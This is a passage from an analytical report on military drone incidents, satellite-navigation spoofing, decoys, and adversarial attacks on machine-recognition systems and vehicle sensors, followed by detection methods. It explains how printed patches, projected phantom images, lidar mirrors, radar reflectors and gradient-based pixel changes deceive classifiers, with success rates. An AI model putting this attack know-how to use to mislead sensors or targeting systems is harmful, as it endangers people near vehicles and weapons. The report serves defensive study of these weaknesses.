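Ownership matters less to the decision to shoot than it did over the Red Sea, because no one is on board and a Ukrainian drone with a live warhead is as dangerous to the people beneath it as a Russian one. Newsday (2026) reports that Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, gave the drone's trajectory as the reason for shooting it down on 19 May, while saying that it was most probably meant for Russian targets. Shooting down an ally's weapon was therefore a reasonable choice rather than a friendly-fire mistake.

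A government's response depends on who owns the drone. If Latvia had taken the Rēzekne strike for a Russian attack, it could have asked its allies for a military response. Instead, its foreign minister saw no reason even to request consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. Investigators can take days or months to establish ownership, as they did in Latvia and Finland, so it helps that a country can destroy a drone immediately and decide whom to blame later.

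An opponent could exploit the assumption that intruders are strays. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung describes a possible Russian attack disguised as another Ukrainian accident, which would leave allies arguing about whether it was deliberate and whether they could still trust Ukraine. According to Watling and Bronk, defenders in Jordan made a similar assumption in January 2024, when they mistook an attack drone for one of their own. Every genuine stray makes a disguised attack more convincing, but no one has shown that Russia has carried one out in the Baltic.

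### Forty-three shots at Borris

Fear of drones can also endanger the wrong aircraft when there is no known spoofing. On 28 September 2025, soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees at Borris, a military camp in western Denmark, fired 43 shots at what they took to be drones. A Norwegian airliner was passing at the time, but no shots hit it.

By 28 September, the soldiers at Borris had reasons to expect drones, and a moving light in the sky would have looked like another one. Less than a week earlier, unknown drones had reportedly flown over Copenhagen Airport, and later over Danish military sites. According to *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (Grimnes, 2026), observers at Borris had reported a drone hovering 30 metres up and shining a light on a building, and the following night soldiers had fired nine shots at several more without hitting any.

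The Danish military first said the shooting happened at 8.20 p.m., after the airliner had gone. The broadcaster TV 2 then found a message that a local resident had sent at 8.09 p.m.: "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". Flight data showed a Widerøe turboprop over the area between 8.06 and 8.07 p.m. sUAS News' *'They just shot at a plane'* (2026) summarises this evidence.

On 1 October 2026 the head of the Danish army, Major General Peter Boysen, admitted that the soldiers had fired between 8.06 and 8.08 p.m. He maintained that they had probably shot at drones, in a completely different direction from the airliner. According to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026), the army says the aircraft was at 2,100 metres and never closer than about 2,700 metres to the soldiers, while their ammunition could reach a height of only about 1,900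 metres. sUAS News gives the aircraft's height as 2,800 metres. The army command had worked out the correct time before its first report, and its new account does not explain why that report gave a later one.

The ammunition's limited range is a good reason to think the airliner was safe, but it doesn't show what the soldiers were aiming at. People judge distance badly when they see only lights against a dark sky. At 2,700 metres, an aircraft 33 metres long looks as big as a one-metre drone about 80 metres away. The matching times and the resident's message make it plausible that the soldiers mistook the airliner for drones, but their account of the direction counts against it. Drones and an airliner could also have been there at the same time, and the public evidence does not settle which explanation is right.

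The soldiers could have learned that an airliner was overhead by calling air traffic control or checking a flight-tracking display. Spoofing would make these checks less reliable, because airliners usually broadcast positions that they get from satellite navigation. In a spoofed area, the display might show an aircraft in empty sky and nothing at the aircraft's real position.

### Keeping the drones on course

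Authentication lets a receiver reject counterfeit civil signals. Galileo's satellites send their data with a short code computed with a secret key, then broadcast the key about half a minute later. The receiver stores the data and checks the code when the key arrives. To forge the code, an attacker would need the key before its release. A drone flying at 50 metres per second travels only about 1.5 km during the wait.

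Authentication protects the content of the message but not its time of arrival. An opponent who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them can pass along valid codes with a false delay, which the receiver then uses to calculate distance. Encrypted military signals also keep the signal pattern secret, so a forger cannot generate it but can still rebroadcast it. They require special receivers and keys, which governments may hesitate to put in expendable drones that crash in enemy territory. Neither method restores a position lost to jamming, so authentication would probably have done little for the four drones in Finland.

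Inertial navigation works without outside signals. Gyroscopes and other instruments track each turn and change of speed, and the drone adds these up to estimate its position. The BBC analysis gives the example of a drone whose satellite fix places it near Tver while its own instruments place it near Pskov, hundreds of kilometres away. The drone can ignore the satellites and keep flying on its own estimate. But inertial errors grow with distance. If the estimate may be off by 16 km, the drone has to accept satellite positions that differ from it by that much, or it would reject genuine corrections, so it could also accept a false shift of 10 km.

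Visual navigation compares the ground below with stored pictures. Radio interference cannot alter the view, so the camera is an independent channel. However, cloud, darkness, snow and open water can leave it with little to compare. If Kairišs is right about Rēzekne, a camera can also make matters worse when the software uses it to find a target without first confirming the drone's location. A fibre-optic cable gives short-range drones a control link that no one can jam, but it is of no use over the hundreds of kilometres to Primorsk.

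Ukraine could also program its drones to disarm themselves and come down after ten minutes without a trusted position. At 50 metres per second, a drone could travel at most 30 km in that time, so a route more than 30 km inside Russia would keep even a badly lost drone out of Latvia. This would work only if the drone could detect that its position was unreliable, which authentication would help it do. But Russia could then bring down every such drone by jamming a zone more than 30 km deep, and routes farther from the border might expose the drones to more air defences.

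Warnings between allies can give defenders more time without any change to the drones. On 19 May Latvia alerted Estonia before the drone arrived, and Estonia tracked it until the Romanian jets fired, according to an Estonian defence ministry post quoted by UNITED24 Media (2026). Ukraine could warn earlier, because it knows when its drones leave and where they should be. But each detail it shares could help Russia if leaked. The Latvian ministry withheld the model of the drone shot down in August for a similar reason.

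Allied warnings can be wrong too. On 15 May Finnish authorities told the 1.8 million people of the Uusimaa region to stay indoors, and Helsinki Airport stopped flights for several hours. No drone entered Finnish airspace. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) attributes the alert to an apparent Ukrainian error, though Russian air defences may also have shot the drones down on the way. A mistaken warning that only sends people indoors disrupts their morning, but the same warning would be more dangerous if it led a crew to treat the next unidentified aircraft as a drone.

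## Deceiving machine recognition with decoys and altered images

The drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026 were real weapons. The decoy drones that Russia launches at Ukraine are meant mainly to look like something more dangerous on radar, and Ukrainian air defences have spent ammunition on them since 2024. Researchers have also deceived machine-learning models with altered images, but they have done so in simulations, car parks and road tests. There is no publicly known case of such an altered input, called an adversarial example, making a weapon fire.

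### Foam and wood over Ukraine

Russia mixes two kinds of unarmed decoy with its Shahed attack drones, the foam-bodied Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses a radar wave and reflects it back towards its source. Maurin (2026) writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that the echo is close enough to a Shahed's for defenders to treat the decoy as a threat. The Israeli decoys in the Bekaa Valley worked in much the same way, but Israel used them for one attack, while Russia sends decoys repeatedly.

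Maurin cites press reports that decoys made up half of each swarm, and links to a Ukrainian report that gives about 40%. The share has probably been lower in some recent weeks. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones from 22 to 28 November 2026, and 1,126 of them were jet-powered Shaheds, according to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Decoys and ordinary Shaheds made up the other 40% or so. Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) counted 6,421 Russian drones over all of November, about 44% of them jet-powered. The mix also varies by night. Only 64 of the 433 drones in the attack that ended on the morning of 1 November had jet engines, according to NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026). These counts give only an upper limit for decoys because they do not separate them from ordinary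 Shaheds.

Decoys also make it harder to judge how well a defence is working. In that last week of November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet-powered drones and stopped 91% of the others. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, put the number that got through at 255 jet-powered drones and about 70 others. If half of the roughly 780 non-jet drones were decoys, the 91% could mean that Ukraine stopped every ordinary Shahed, or only 82% of them and every decoy.

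According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A $500,000 missile therefore costs at least 50 times as much as the decoy it destroys. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, whose development Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) trace in *A war of drones*. One of them, the Sting, costs $2,500, so a defender can use up to four against a $10,000 decoy without spending more than the decoy cost. Cheap interceptors also save time because, if no friendly aircraft are nearby, a crew that can afford to shoot at every drone does not first have to work out which ones are armed. Ukraine now builds its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences in the same way.

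Even a crew that recognises a Gerbera can no longer safely ignore it. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has described a new version, the Gerbera-2, with a 25 kg warhead and a range of 1,200 km. If an armed Gerbera would do $200,000 of damage, it is worth firing a $2,500 interceptor at each one once more than one in 80 is armed. Russia can therefore make all its decoys worth shooting at by arming a few.

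Russia has put mannequins in trenches to deceive Ukrainian drones, as Miller (2026) reported in *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones*. The report raises the possibility that an AI system would waste ammunition on a dummy. A mannequin could deceive a human drone pilot just as well, so the practice is weak evidence about machine recognition.

### A false radio call at Kotlyne

Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. On the night of 5 January 2025, his side did not know whether Russian troops had taken a trench at nearby Kotlyne that Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy the next day. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended to be in the trench and radioed for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, and searching the trench. His side had learned who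 held the position without losses.

Maurin makes clear that this deceived people. He argues that armies should now also try to deceive the automated chain that detects, classifies and selects targets, but he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new false signature to work best the first time an opponent meets it, because once the opponent has confirmed examples, a retrained system will label the signature as fake. A decoy that fails might still take up an analyst's attention or a computer's capacity. To his credit, Maurin treats all this as hypothesis, even though he founded a company that develops decoys and would gain if armies agreed with him.

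The Luneburg lens on the Gerbera drones flown over Ukraine changes the radar echo itself, so a radar operator and a learned classifier both start from the same misleading measurement. The drones' success therefore does not show that a classifier is easier to deceive than an operator.

### Chinese plans for deceiving AI

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treat an opponent's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue side fired at decoy guns and at equipment that imitated the signatures of troops, and appeared to have destroyed the Red side's artillery. Its shots gave away its positions, and it had lost more than half its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. An American brigade got a similar result with inflatable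 guns and radio transmitters in Germany in 2025.

The Zhurihe account comes from the winning commander. Blue used AI-assisted targeting, but the account does not show whether the software or the people relying on it made the mistake.

PLA writers divide attacks on machine recognition into those on data, algorithms and computing power. To corrupt the data, troops would use coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look like another to cameras, radars and heat sensors, or copy the other vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms would use specially designed inputs and unexpected manoeuvres. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to floods of electronic noise that keep an opponent's processors busy.

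The PLA also expects others to use such deception against it. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added real and false targets to its reconnaissance drills. The army's newspaper, PLA Daily, has warned commanders against depending too much on technology and urged them to practise overruling bad advice from a machine.

Chinese companies sell equipment that fits these plans. One advertises inflatable, full-size radar vehicles with moving parts, and another sells camouflage against radar, infrared and visible light. The advertisements show that the equipment is for sale, but they are poor evidence that it works. A good deal of "counter-AI warfare" is a newer name for ordinary military deception, since much of this equipment would also deceive a human observer.

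### How an altered image exploits a model

An adversarial example works differently from a decoy. It exploits the way a particular model turns an image into a decision. In the simplest kind of model, each pixel's brightness x has a weight w, and the model adds up the products to get a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose a model scores a 10,000-pixel image by multiplying each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. It reports a tank if the score is above zero. An attacker makes each pixel 0.01 brighter where its weight is positive and 0.01 darker where it is negative. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the score, but together the 10,000 changes add 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01. A person would see almost no difference between the attacker's image and the randomly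 altered one.

Modern recognition models stack many such sums with other operations between them, so the attacker uses the gradient, a list of how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel. Outdoors, nobody can adjust every pixel a camera records, so researchers print a conspicuous pattern, called an adversarial patch, and place it on or near an object.

An attacker needs a copy of the model to calculate the gradient exactly. Without one, the attacker can train a substitute and hope that the same pattern also works on the real model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American policy institute, tested how much the lack of a copy matters. They trained a small model that classified 73% of test images correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to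 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data cut it to 18%. Secrecy therefore gave little protection, though the test used a simple model, small everyday images and direct changes to the image files.

An attacker can create other false images without knowing anything about the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes an attack in which a projector casts false lane markings onto a road. It distinguishes this from adversarial examples because the markings also look plausible to people and exploit what the model is meant to do. A decoy works the same way. A model that labels an inflatable gun as a gun has recognised the shape correctly, so making the model resistant to tiny pixel changes would not help.

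### Printed patterns seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on and around cars outdoors. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. They filmed three cars from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. One kind of patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on the car's roof, and the other consisted of strips on the ground around the car.

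When Woo and Lee pasted the patterns into images by computer, the strips worked better. They cut the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better. In the street, it cut confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips cut it by 25% to 57%. In the car park, the reductions ranged from 25% to 79%. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips, together with changes in viewpoint, spoiled their effect, whereas the roof patch moved with the car.

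Part of the effect came simply from covering the car. In the computer test, a random pattern on the roof reduced the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern reduced it to 6%. The optimised pattern's advantage was clearer on the confidence measure, which it cut by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one. The outdoor results include no random pattern for comparison, so they do not show how much a plain sheet of the same size would have achieved.

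RAND's researchers found that their patches worked less well outdoors. In digital tests, the patches had reduced detection to almost nothing in all three models. The researchers then drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). On the Jeep, the patches confused the models from low heights but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

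Woo and Lee's patches worked at 60 metres, so 30 metres is not a general limit, but large surveillance aircraft fly much higher. At 25,000 feet, through the same lens, a pattern would have to be about 150 metres wide to look as large as the roof patch did at 60 metres. Zhang and colleagues similarly estimated that a patch might need to be the size of a football field. A zoom lens weakens this argument, because it enlarges the pattern along with the vehicle.

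They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would still let the model recognise a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That matches video at 30 frames a second with one recognition in every 100 frames, and would be enough for software to follow the vehicle. The calculation treats each frame as independent. If the patch fails only from certain angles, the recognitions will come in clusters, and the vehicle may stay hidden for much longer between them.

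### Radar reflectors and distorted voices

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a detailed picture of the ground. These pictures are hard for people to read, so automatic recognition is attractive. The RAND team added a simulated one-foot-wide reflector to military vehicles in radar images, and the recognition model's accuracy score fell from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. A reflector also makes a bright spot, which may draw attention to the vehicle it is meant to hide.

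In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) later made the simulated attack more realistic by no longer assuming that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. With four reflectors and full knowledge of one model, their simulated attack deceived that model 69.1% of the time across a range of viewing angles. They note that no one has yet physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on such a radar. The attack causes the model to misclassify a target that is already there, rather than creating a false one on empty ground.

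An opponent who can spoof a radar by replaying its pulses may not need methods aimed at machine recognition, because false objects in the radar picture deceive people as well as models. Zhang and colleagues saw no reason for an attacker with the equipment to do this to target only the AI, although the attacker would need precise information about the radar's position.

Their tests on recorded speech also favoured simple methods. A program identified speakers of Mandarin correctly 82% of the time. The researchers then altered the recordings in four ways:

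| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The adversarial method was at a disadvantage here because its inventors had designed it to mislead transcription software, not to disguise a speaker. It left fewer traces than the cruder changes, but it required full knowledge of the target and did not work reliably over the air. When the researchers sent recordings through a real radio, static ruined automatic transcription of both the altered and the unaltered ones.

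The RAND team concluded from these tests that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic papers imply. Such attacks require detailed knowledge and favourable conditions, and cheaper methods such as camouflage often work better. The study deliberately left out attacks that create false targets, the kind that would make an automated defence fire.

### Creating a false object

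Later research on cars suggests that creating a false object can be much easier than hiding a real one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods of hiding road signs on four commercial car models. The papers that introduced those methods had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when a pattern designed for one recognition model was tried on another. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of method, sign and vehicle had no effect, although one method worked every time against a particular function.

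The researchers traced much of this resistance to memory. Once a car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, while a false sign has to succeed only once. If each look gives the attacker an independent chance p of success, the chances over n looks are

hiding: pⁿ  creating: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

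| Chance of success per look | Hiding a sign for 10 looks | Creating a false sign within 10 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |

The success rates in the table are invented. Wang and colleagues modelled this difference mathematically but did not road-test the commercial cars with false signs. A weapon that keeps the first label it gives a tracked object would have the same weakness.

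Designers can require several detections in a row before the system accepts an object. If the false sign has a 50% chance of being detected per look, requiring three detections in a row lowers the chance that the system accepts it within ten looks from 99.9% to 51%, and requiring five lowers it to 11%. The system then needs two or four extra looks before it reacts to a real object. Like any method that relies on observing for longer with one sensor, this helps only against a fake that works intermittently.

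Discarding earlier observations can also be dangerous, as a 2018 accident that involved no deception showed. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. American accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

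*PHANTOM* (2025) used simulated driving to test distorted pictures on the road that looked like solid objects from the driver's position. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the pictures deceived the recognition models every time from 7 to 8 metres away. In the evening and at night, they succeeded 50% to 100% of the time at 4 to 7 metres. At 50 miles per hour, only 0.18 seconds remained between detection and the risk of a collision. A car covers about four metres in that time, so the software braked hard without time to check the detection. An attacker can therefore prevent such a check by making the fake visible only from close range.

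### How briefly a fake has to appear

In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel measured how long a false image must last to fool the Mobileye 630 PRO. This windscreen camera reads road signs and alerts the driver but cannot brake. The researchers projected speed-limit signs onto a screen while driving towards it at about 25 km/h. Signs that lasted 100 milliseconds fooled the camera, but shorter ones failed, probably because it did not take pictures fast enough to catch them.

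The device rejected signs of the wrong shape but accepted signs in the wrong colours. It also accepted some speed limits that do not exist, reading 88 as 80. On a city street with a limit of 30 km/h, the researchers projected a sign from a drone and made the device report a limit of 90 km/h.

They later tested a Tesla Model X, which can brake by itself. *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that a false image reliably deceived the Tesla when it lasted 0.42 seconds, while an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, reports that a stop sign inserted into a billboard advertisement for 0.125 seconds stopped a Tesla. Both Tesla figures can be right if very short images work only some of the time.

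A system that reacts faster can be deceived by an image shown for less time. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the software needs three matching pictures before it reacts, a fake has to last about 100 milliseconds. Requiring 12 pictures raises that to 400 milliseconds, but a car at 90 km/h then covers 10 metres during the check instead of 2.5. The two products fit this pattern, since the image had to be shown longer to deceive the Tesla, but they are not a controlled comparison because they differ in much besides speed. A device that only alerts the driver can also tolerate more false alarms than one that brakes.

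The Tesla had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found nothing solid where the image appeared. The researchers think it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy of trusting the camera when the other sensors disagree. Researcher Ben Nassi told WIRED that a car that ignored every object its other sensors had not confirmed would probably have some accidents. Tesla replied that its system is for attentive drivers who are ready to take over.

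Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect at the self-driving car company Cruise, did not consider the attack serious. He pointed out that fully autonomous cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light and would not respond to a picture on a billboard. That is a good answer to the billboard attack, but lidar can be deceived with mirrors. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests in which mirrors made a real vehicle's lidar detect obstacles that were not there. The vehicle ran in fully autonomous mode, with a safety driver present. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the false obstacle appeared only when the vehicle was a few metres away, and the vehicle braked sharply. At 45 degrees, the obstacle appeared earlier, and the vehicle slowed before stopping.

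A car that brakes for a false obstacle can drive on when the obstacle disappears, unless it has been hit from behind, but a launched missile is much harder to call back. If a weapon in automatic mode needed only a tenth of a second of evidence to fire, it could launch at a target that had vanished before anyone looked at the screen.

### GARD and SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two programmes on these problems. Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) set out to develop defences against deceptive inputs in general. NDTV gives the example of a visual pattern making an AI system mistake a bus full of passengers for a tank.

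GARD's public results are mostly tools. Its researchers released a virtual test platform called Armory, a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, a collection of images of physical patches, and examples of common defences for others to test. They also gave some tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The tools make it easier to compare defences under the same conditions, but they do not show how much harder any particular weapon has become to deceive.

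A later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, apparently DARPA's own, the programme is needed because researchers have usually tested patches and similar attacks in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. No results from SABER appear to be public, so outsiders have to judge the military risk largely from tests on cars and commercial drones.

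### How serious is the military threat?

RAND's researchers think the academic literature exaggerates the danger of specially calculated patterns that hide objects. Defense One warns more broadly that the American military's enthusiasm for AI could create new weaknesses, and it considers anything the PLA might do to mislead a machine, including using inflatable vehicles and false radio signals. They could both be right, because armies might have little to fear from calculated patterns but a great deal to fear from the wider range of deception.

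In *SoK*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) identified 103 ways in which false sensor data could mislead a robotic vehicle, only 26 of which earlier researchers had demonstrated. They judged that most of the others would be easy to carry out with known techniques. There is reason to test such judgements on finished products, because 28 of the 30 combinations tried on commercial cars failed.

Another argument for calm is that defenders can adapt. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways round the other's radar. Once someone notices an attack on an AI system, engineers can often send out a software update within hours, but noticing may take much longer, and developing the fix can take days or weeks. A deception that works only once can still be decisive if the opponent saves it for a critical moment. Israel's attack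 in the Bekaa Valley was largely over in minutes.

RAND's reassuring conclusion applies best to the situation it studied, in which distant aircraft search for a vehicle using several kinds of sensor and people review what the software finds. It applies less well to a small attack drone that chooses its own target with one camera. Such a drone makes its final choice at close range, where printed patterns work best. Woo and Lee's patches were effective from 60 metres, a distance that a drone diving at 20 metres per second covers in three seconds. RAND estimates that a patch that works 99% of the time still lets the software identify the object correctly once every 3.3 seconds, which may be too late. Target-recognition software may already have chosen a wrong target without any deception, if it guided the two stray Ukrainian drones that reached the oil depot in Rēzekne.

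## Ways to detect false data, and what each costs in time

Exchanging coded radio signals with an aircraft takes about a thousandth of a second. One well-studied way of protecting an image classifier against altered pictures takes about two minutes per picture. Other checks take times between these two. A radar can pause at random to test whether its echoes pause too, a computer can test whether a track moves as a real object could, and a crew can compare independent sensors. Speed alone is a poor guide to a check's value, because the two fastest checks cannot recognise a decoy.

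### Coded replies and the meaning of silence

An IFF set tests whether an aircraft holds a secret key without making it transmit the key. In Mode 4, the encrypted mode that coalition aircraft used over Iraq in 2003, the set sends an encrypted query. A friendly transponder with the same key works out the answer and sends back a short group of pulses after a delay that depends on the code. An aircraft without the key has to guess the delay. If there are 16 possible delays, one guess in 16 is right, and five guesses in a row are right about once in a million attempts. Radio waves take 0.67 milliseconds to reach an aircraft 100 km away and return, so even 50 queries add about 33 milliseconds of travel time.

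An opponent who records a Mode 4 exchange can try to replay it while the key is still valid. In its successor, Mode 5, the correct reply also depends on the time of day, so a recording soon becomes useless. Mode 5 also uses stronger encryption and spreads its signal over a wider band of frequencies, which makes it harder to jam. At the more advanced level of Mode 5, the aircraft also reports its position, which the defender can compare with the radar track. Just before firing, a crew can send a special query that a friendly transponder answers even if its pilot has put it on standby. Authenticated navigation signals also rely on a code that nobody can compute without the key.

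Investigators thought the British Tornado's transponder had probably lost power in the 2003 incident. If it had, Mode 5 would not have saved the aircraft. Mode 5 can also fail in a new way, because a transponder whose clock is wrong will compute the wrong answer.

Friendly aircraft fail to answer identification queries for many ordinary reasons, such as wrong keys, jamming or a wing that blocks the antenna during a turn. Airliners do not carry military codes. At the Iraq war's ratio of about 4,000 friendly flights to each hostile missile, a failure rate of one in 100 would have meant 40 silent friendly aircraft for every missile. Silence alone would have justified odds of 5:1 that an object was hostile only if no more than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 failed to answer.

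A correct reply is much better evidence than silence. A defence can therefore let a valid reply block a shot, as Aegis does, without treating silence as a reason to fire. An opponent could exploit this rule by capturing a working transponder with current keys, or could remove the protection from friendly aircraft by jamming their replies. When no reply comes, the crew learns little and has to spend more time on a different check.

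### Pausing the sensor at random

A radar is an active sensor, which means it sends out a signal and measures what comes back. If it stops transmitting, a real object has nothing to reflect, so any signal that still arrives must come from somewhere else. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*, used this in a method called PyCRA, which switches the sensor's transmitter off at random moments. A crude spoofer keeps transmitting and is detected at once. A more careful one stops when it detects the pause, but it can't predict when the pause will come and its hardware takes time to shut off, so some of its signal still arrives after the pause begins.

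The sensor's own signal also takes time to die away, sometimes longer than the attacker's. PyCRA therefore uses a mathematical model of the sensor to predict how the reading should fade, and measures the average squared difference between the real reading y and the prediction ŷ over the T measurements in the pause:

g = (1/T) · Σ (y − ŷ)².

If g exceeds a limit based on the sensor's normal noise, PyCRA raises an alarm. In one demonstration, the attacker's signal vanished in 2 milliseconds and the sensor's own signal took 35 milliseconds, but the difference was large enough to detect the attack.

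Shoukry and colleagues tested PyCRA on a magnetic sensor that measures a wheel's speed from the teeth of a passing metal ring, using a second coil to simulate the attacker. At 10,000 measurements a second, PyCRA accurately separated attacked signals from normal ones if the attacker took at least 500 to 700 microseconds to fall silent. At 30,000 measurements a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. Commercial coils powerful enough for such an attack took much longer than that to fall silent. Working out which part of the signal was false, and so recovering the true wheel speed, took longer than detection, at 10 to 15 milliseconds in most cases.

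The PyCRA paper presents the error rates for the wheel sensor as curves because they depend on where the designer sets the alarm limit. A lower limit catches faster attackers but causes more false alarms. In a separate test on a reader for radio access tags, with more than an hour of recordings, PyCRA detected every eavesdropping antenna close enough to pick up the exchange.

An attacker must also recognise when the sensor starts transmitting again. PyCRA makes this harder by resuming at reduced strength for a random time. Halving the strength quadruples the time the attacker needs to notice the change with the same reliability. More pauses also make detection more likely. If each pause has a probability α of exposing the attack, K pauses expose it with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ, which is 63% for α = 1% and K = 100.

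These delays are tiny for air defence, since a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in 15 milliseconds. But Shoukry and colleagues only suggest that the method would suit radar and did not test it on one. The method also cannot expose a physical decoy, because a decoy's echo stops when the radar does, just as an aircraft's would. Random pauses would not have helped the Syrian crews in the Bekaa Valley identify the Israeli drones as decoys.

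A spoofer that copies each radar pulse and sends it back late would also pass. When there is no pulse to copy, it transmits nothing, so its false echo stops just when the echo from a real object farther away than the spoofer would. Random timing is more useful against false objects that appear closer than the spoofer, because the attacker would have to transmit before the pulse arrived.

Skipping radar pulses might have helped identify the false tracks over Iraq, if Postol is right that one Patriot radar was receiving echoes of another's pulses. When the radar skipped a pulse, the echo from a real aircraft would have disappeared, while the false one would have continued. PyCRA becomes less reliable if heat or ageing means the sensor no longer matches its model, or if attackers obtain faster hardware.

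### Testing whether the movement is possible

Suppose a radar tracks a missile and updates its position once a second. A missile that can turn at 9 g, about 88 metres per second squared, can move at most ½ × 88 × 1², or 44 metres, off a straight path in that second. If the next reading is 500 metres from the predicted position, it cannot be from the same missile. The computer can apply this test to readings it already has, so the only delay is the one or two seconds it takes to receive one or two more.

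Checks of this kind can also compare a track with how the supposed object normally behaves. Near Karbala in 2003, the officers of the second Patriot battery looked at the flight data behind the "ballistic missile" label and held fire. In 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two jets whose height and speed did not fit a sea-skimming missile. In both cases the flight data came from the same radar as the false label, and a crew could have read it in seconds.

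The limits are hard to set, because tight ones may make the computer reject a real missile that manoeuvres unexpectedly, while loose ones leave room for slow deception. A limit of 44 metres per reading would let an attacker shift a position by 40 metres a second, or 10 km in just over four minutes. Xu and colleagues describe an attack that used a pen-sized transmitter costing $223 to guide a vehicle to the wrong destination through small, continual changes to its satellite-derived position. Such an attack suits a long drone flight much better than a missile engagement that lasts 100 seconds.

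Medici, LaValle and Sakçak (2025), in *Optimal Control of Sensor-Induced Illusions on Robotic Agents*, show mathematically how false readings can pass a plausibility check. They call a robot's position estimate plausible if at least one position in its own model of the world would explain the readings. Their robot finds its position from the strength of signals from three towers, using the rule

r = s/(1 + d²),

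where r is the strength it measures, s is the strength at the tower and d is the distance. Suppose the robot assumes that s is 100. At a distance of 3 it should measure 10. If an attacker raises the tower's strength to 200, the robot measures 20 and calculates a distance of 2. As long as the attacker adjusts all three towers so that the calculated distances meet at one point, the readings look consistent. The attacker can then lead the robot to a different place while its calculated position matches its intended goal.

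Medici and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything, including the robot's true position, and that the robot has no defences against spoofing. They show that plausible readings can be false, but not how hard it would be to feed such readings to a military system.

NORAD's two false alarms show the same limit with accidental false data. In June 1980, the missile counts didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, which helped officers dismiss them. In November 1979, the screens showed a scenario designed to resemble an attack, so a plausibility test alone would not have caught it. A decoy drone is even harder to catch this way because it is a real flying object.

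### Three sensors, one of them compromised

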